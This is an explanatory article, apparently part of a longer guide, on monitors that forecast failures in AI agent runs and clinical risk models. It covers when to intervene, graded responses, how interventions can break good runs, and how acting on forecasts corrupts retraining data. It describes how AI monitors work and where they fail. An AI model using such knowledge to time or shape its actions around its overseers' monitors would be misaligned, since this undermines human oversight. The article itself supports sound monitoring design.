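The 30 percent is an average over strong and weak alarms. A monitor with accurate probabilities can still act late in a run if it responds only to forecasts above 0.33.

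### When the intervention breaks a good run

An interruption can also turn a success into a failure. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three language-model agents. A small critic model estimated the chance of failure during each run. If the estimate exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or kept the action and added a warning. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training.

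Let p now be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. Let r be the share of those failures that become successes with the monitor, and d the share of successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive if p > d/(r + d). This threshold helps decide whether to switch the monitor on at all, while the earlier one applies to a single forecast.

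The table gives success rates in percent without the monitor and with the best of four monitor settings.

| Agent | Answering questions | General assistant tasks | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

The only clear improvement is Qwen's on the household tasks, where it nearly always failed without help. A pilot on 50 of those tasks had predicted a benefit because Qwen's failure rate, 89 percent, was above the threshold of 82 percent calculated from an r of about 12 percent and a d of about 56 percent. However, at that failure rate 50 tasks include only about five successes, so the estimate of d is rough. A pilot of this size can detect a loss like MiniMax's 25 points more reliably than a gain of two or three points.

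Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. On the question-answering tasks, Qwen succeeded 57 percent of the time with no monitor, 54 percent with the critic's best threshold, and 53 percent with a simple rule that allowed interventions only after step 5. Acting early therefore isn't always best, even though it gives a correction more time to work.

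Better forecasts would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on these questions by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would raise it by 7 to 11 points, but that requires a perfect judge and tasks that an agent can repeat without side effects. It would not work for sending a payment, for example.

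### Waiting for a sharper forecast

Suppose the forecast probability of harm is 0.2, the harm would be a loss of 10, and intervening incurs a loss of 1. Acting now has an effectiveness of 0.8, so the average gain is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 0.6. If the monitor waits one step, the forecast will rise to 0.65 in a quarter of cases and fall to 0.05 in the rest. The monitor would then intervene only in the cases where the forecast rose.

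- If the effectiveness has fallen to 0.6, waiting gains ¼ × (0.65 × 0.6 × 10 − 1) = 0.73 on average, so it is better to wait.
- If the effectiveness has fallen to 0.3, waiting gains only 0.24, so it is better to act now.

The two choices are equal at an effectiveness of about 0.52. Waiting helps because it avoids three-quarters of the interventions. There would be no reason to wait for new evidence that couldn't change the decision.

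Statisticians study a similar problem, called early classification, in which one chooses when to stop measuring and commit to a prediction (*Early Classification of Time Series*, 2024). The total penalty is the sum of a penalty for a wrong prediction and a penalty for delay. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much future measurements will improve the prediction and weighs that against the penalty for waiting. Looking ahead in this way explained much of the methods' performance in the paper's experiments. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) examines the problem of penalties that change after deployment.

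Alarms differ from ordinary early classification because announcing early that a case will go well usually brings no benefit. A case may also end before the monitor receives another reading. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues studied alarm timing under these conditions, using records of loan applications at a Dutch bank, Italian traffic fines and Dutch unemployment benefits. The bad outcomes included a customer refusing a loan offer, an unpaid fine going to debt collection and a person receiving too much benefit.

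The team trained a model to predict a case's outcome after each recorded event. They chose the alarm threshold that gave the lowest total cost on separate past cases, then tested it on the newest 20 percent of cases. In the main test, interventions became steadily less effective from the start of a case to its end.

The tuned threshold had a lower average cost than never raising an alarm, always raising one at the start, or using a fixed threshold of 0.5. The only exception was traffic fines, where never raising an alarm was slightly better when the bad outcome cost only twice as much as the intervention.

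The team also tried more elaborate timing rules:

- Waiting until the forecast had stayed above the threshold for several events in a row sometimes cut costs by 20 percent or more. In most settings it made no difference, often because the tuning chose not to wait.
- Using one threshold early in a case and another later usually helped, especially when costs rose and fell during the case.
- Adding more thresholds sometimes raised costs, because the thresholds fitted the tuning cases too closely.

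No one acted on these alarms. The team calculated the savings from old records and assumed values for cost and effectiveness. The results therefore compare timing rules under those assumptions, but don't show that calling a loan customer changes the customer's mind.

If a monitor can intervene more than once, the value of acting now depends on what it can still do later. *SCOPE* (De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by estimating the effect of the last possible intervention first and working back to the earliest. It learns directly from past records and doesn't need a simulator.

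### Slowing, asking, switching or stopping

A monitor doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping the run. Suppose the loss is still 10 and four responses are available:

| Response | Cost | Effectiveness | Worth using above | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Ask a person | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | 1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
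| Stop the run | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | above 0.50 |

The last column compares the average gains, p × e × L − c. At a forecast of 0.3, for example, stopping gains 1.0 and the fallback gains 1.4, so both are worthwhile, but the fallback is better.

If a person usually answers too late and the effectiveness of asking drops to 0.2, slowing down works better and carries a smaller penalty, so asking is never the best choice. People also have limited attention. If each of the 135 alarms in the earlier example takes five minutes to check, checking the alarms from 1,000 runs takes more than 11 hours.

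For the bank, calling the cardholder takes more staff time than blocking the card automatically, but does less damage if the payment was genuine. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues therefore suggest calling when fraud is possible and blocking the card when it is nearly certain. They tested a system that could choose between two alarms. Acting on one cost 20 percent more than acting on the other, but compensating for it when it was wrong cost half as much. Using both sometimes cost less than using the better one alone, mainly when mistakes were expensive.

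A response that seems mild may lower an agent's success rate more than one that seems harsher. In ProbGuard's household tests, agents completed far more tasks when warned than when stopped. But on the question-answering tasks, warnings lowered Qwen's success rate to 49.7 percent, while undoing its last action lowered it only to 54.7 percent. Replacing the standard warning with a written explanation raised Qwen's rate to 54.0 percent but cut MiniMax's from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. Developers therefore need to measure each response's effect on the agent that will receive it.

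### Stakes and reversibility

The size of the loss and the chance to undo it both affect the choice. In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a nonprofit that develops guidance on AI, the need for monitoring depends on

- the stakes, which are high for an agent that handles health or financial data and low for one that schedules meetings;
- whether someone can reverse the action, as in a test environment, or can't, as with a payment, a deleted record or a sent message;
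- the agent's affordances, such as a lasting memory or the freedom to combine tools, which can make failures harder to notice.

The report recommends checks before, during and after an action. It doesn't give numerical thresholds, but its first two factors, stakes and reversibility, fit the cost rule directly. Higher stakes mean a larger L and a lower threshold. Reversibility affects how e changes over time. If a backup can restore a deleted file, a correction still works later, and the monitor can wait for more evidence. Once a payment has gone out, e may fall to nearly zero, so the monitor has to check before the payment is sent.

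When the stakes are very high, a forecast may hardly affect the decision. If the loss in the earlier example is 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 1.25 percent. Even runs the monitor doesn't flag fail 1.2 percent of the time, so intervening is close to worthwhile in every run. A fixed rule, such as always asking a person before a large payment, is then simpler and doesn't depend on telling a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk.

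### A prevented failure looks like a false alarm

Suppose the monitor in the base-rate example intervenes early on all 135 alarms and prevents 32 of the 40 failures. The records then show:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 10 |
| Succeeded | 127 | 855 |

The share of alarms that appear to have been real drops from 30 percent to 6 percent, and the share of failures the monitor seems to have caught drops from 80 percent to 44 percent. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes this problem in medicine, where doctors' responses to a prediction change the outcomes in later data.

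Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The new model estimates a 6 percent risk of failure when the danger sign appears, which is below the 12.5 percent threshold, so the monitor stops intervening. The failures return, the next model estimates the true risk of 30 percent, and the interventions start again. If the intervention worked 97 percent of the time, flagged runs would fail less often than the others, and the new model would associate the danger sign with lower risk.

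*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home because of that rating would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse repeated retraining when higher scores lead to stronger interventions. They assume that each new model is trained only on the latest round of data, without accounting for the interventions. The scores may then alternate between two values, as in the example, or settle at a value that includes the effect of the interventions they prompt.

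A forecast isn't necessarily better once it settles on a stable value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30 percent. That score leads to mild treatment, which lowers the risk to 30 percent. The forecast is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than the untreated risk of 50 percent would justify.

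A simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions suggests the damage can be large. As HealthDay reports, Vaid and colleagues set a model to catch 90 percent of hospital deaths. After one retraining, the model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Interventions prompted by one monitor can also corrupt the data used to train another. A model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity when it was trained after hospitals had started using a separate kidney-injury model.

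### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Acting on a forecast can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital doesn't give them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best.

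Suppose the two groups are equally large and survive for six months at these rates:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better after the change because the change made its pessimistic forecasts come true. A hospital that judged the model only by AUROC would count this as an improvement.

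The model still predicts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, but the true figure is now 20 percent, so these forecasts are no longer calibrated. A calibration check would reveal the change, but forecasts also lose calibration when a new treatment helps patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two patient groups and a single earlier treatment rule, that a model stays calibrated only if using it changes no treatment that affects survival. A model that was perfectly calibrated before and after deployment would therefore have been useless for choosing treatments.

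Retraining can strengthen the effect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with a predicted 9 percent chance of survival. Doctors withhold an artificial lung because the forecast is below 10 percent, and the patient dies. The death then enters the next model's training data as further evidence that such patients don't survive. The same can happen with a computer agent if its logs record every stopped run as a failure, because every alarm that stops a run then appears correct.

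The general theory of such forecasts is called performative prediction. According to the overview *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would inevitably change the economy and make the forecast wrong. Later scholars showed that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The 30 percent risk score is one such forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that algorithms can find calibrated forecasts of this kind efficiently, but warns that they aren't always desirable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the problem as a cycle in which deploying a model changes the data used to produce the next one.

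### Learning what would have happened

The easiest remedy is to record every forecast and every intervention. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that hospitals track everyone a model's predictions affect. A log can show which records the interventions altered, but not what would have happened without the interventions.

Adding the intervention to the model as an input doesn't solve this either. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a heart-disease model with blood-pressure medicine as an input, which gives one patient a five-year risk of 15 percent with the medicine and 11 percent without. The medicine probably isn't causing the extra risk, because doctors prescribe it to people who are already less healthy. In the monitor's records, runs with an intervention likewise fail more often, 6 percent of the time compared with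 1 percent for the others. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate the risk under each possible treatment. These models need data on comparable cases with and without the treatment, and they depend on assumptions about why some cases received it and others didn't.

Randomly withholding some interventions provides that comparison. Suppose the monitor ignores one alarm in ten, chosen at random. In 10,000 runs it raises 1,350 alarms and ignores 135, of which about 40 end in failure. The estimated failure rate without intervention is therefore 30 percent, plus or minus about 8 percentage points, which rules out the misleading 6 percent. For retraining, developers can leave out the runs with interventions and count each ignored alarm ten times.

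With this method, the monitor allows 32 failures that it could have prevented. After subtracting the savings from fewer interventions, the net loss is 185, a tenth of the monitor's total benefit. That loss may be acceptable when failures waste computing time but not when they destroy medical records, so the method suits low-stakes, reversible actions. The results may not carry over to high-stakes actions, which can fail for other reasons.

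Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a related method for medicine, in which a random group of patients receives ordinary care without a risk score, and the next model learns only from this group. Patients whom doctors chose not to treat after seeing a score could not serve the same purpose, because the score influenced that choice. A larger group makes the next model more accurate but denies more patients the benefit of the score. Under simplifying assumptions, the total loss from using this method grows no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. With eight times as many patients, that limit is four times as high, so the limit per patient halves. The held-out patients bear part of this loss for everyone else, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives give the whole population inaccurate scores.

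Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether a monitor does more good than harm. In such a trial, some caregivers, chosen at random, can use the model and others can't. The trial compares patients' outcomes directly, so changes in the model's apparent accuracy don't distort the result. But the result isn't available until those outcomes are known, and it doesn't show which individual alarms were correct.

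Developers of software agents and simulated robots can also restart a run from a saved state, once with the intervention and once without it, as in the RESCUE robot tests. This harms nobody and works for high-stakes actions too, but it requires extra computing and a copy that behaves like the real environment. A copied file system may meet that condition, but a simulated customer who has to react to an email probably won't.
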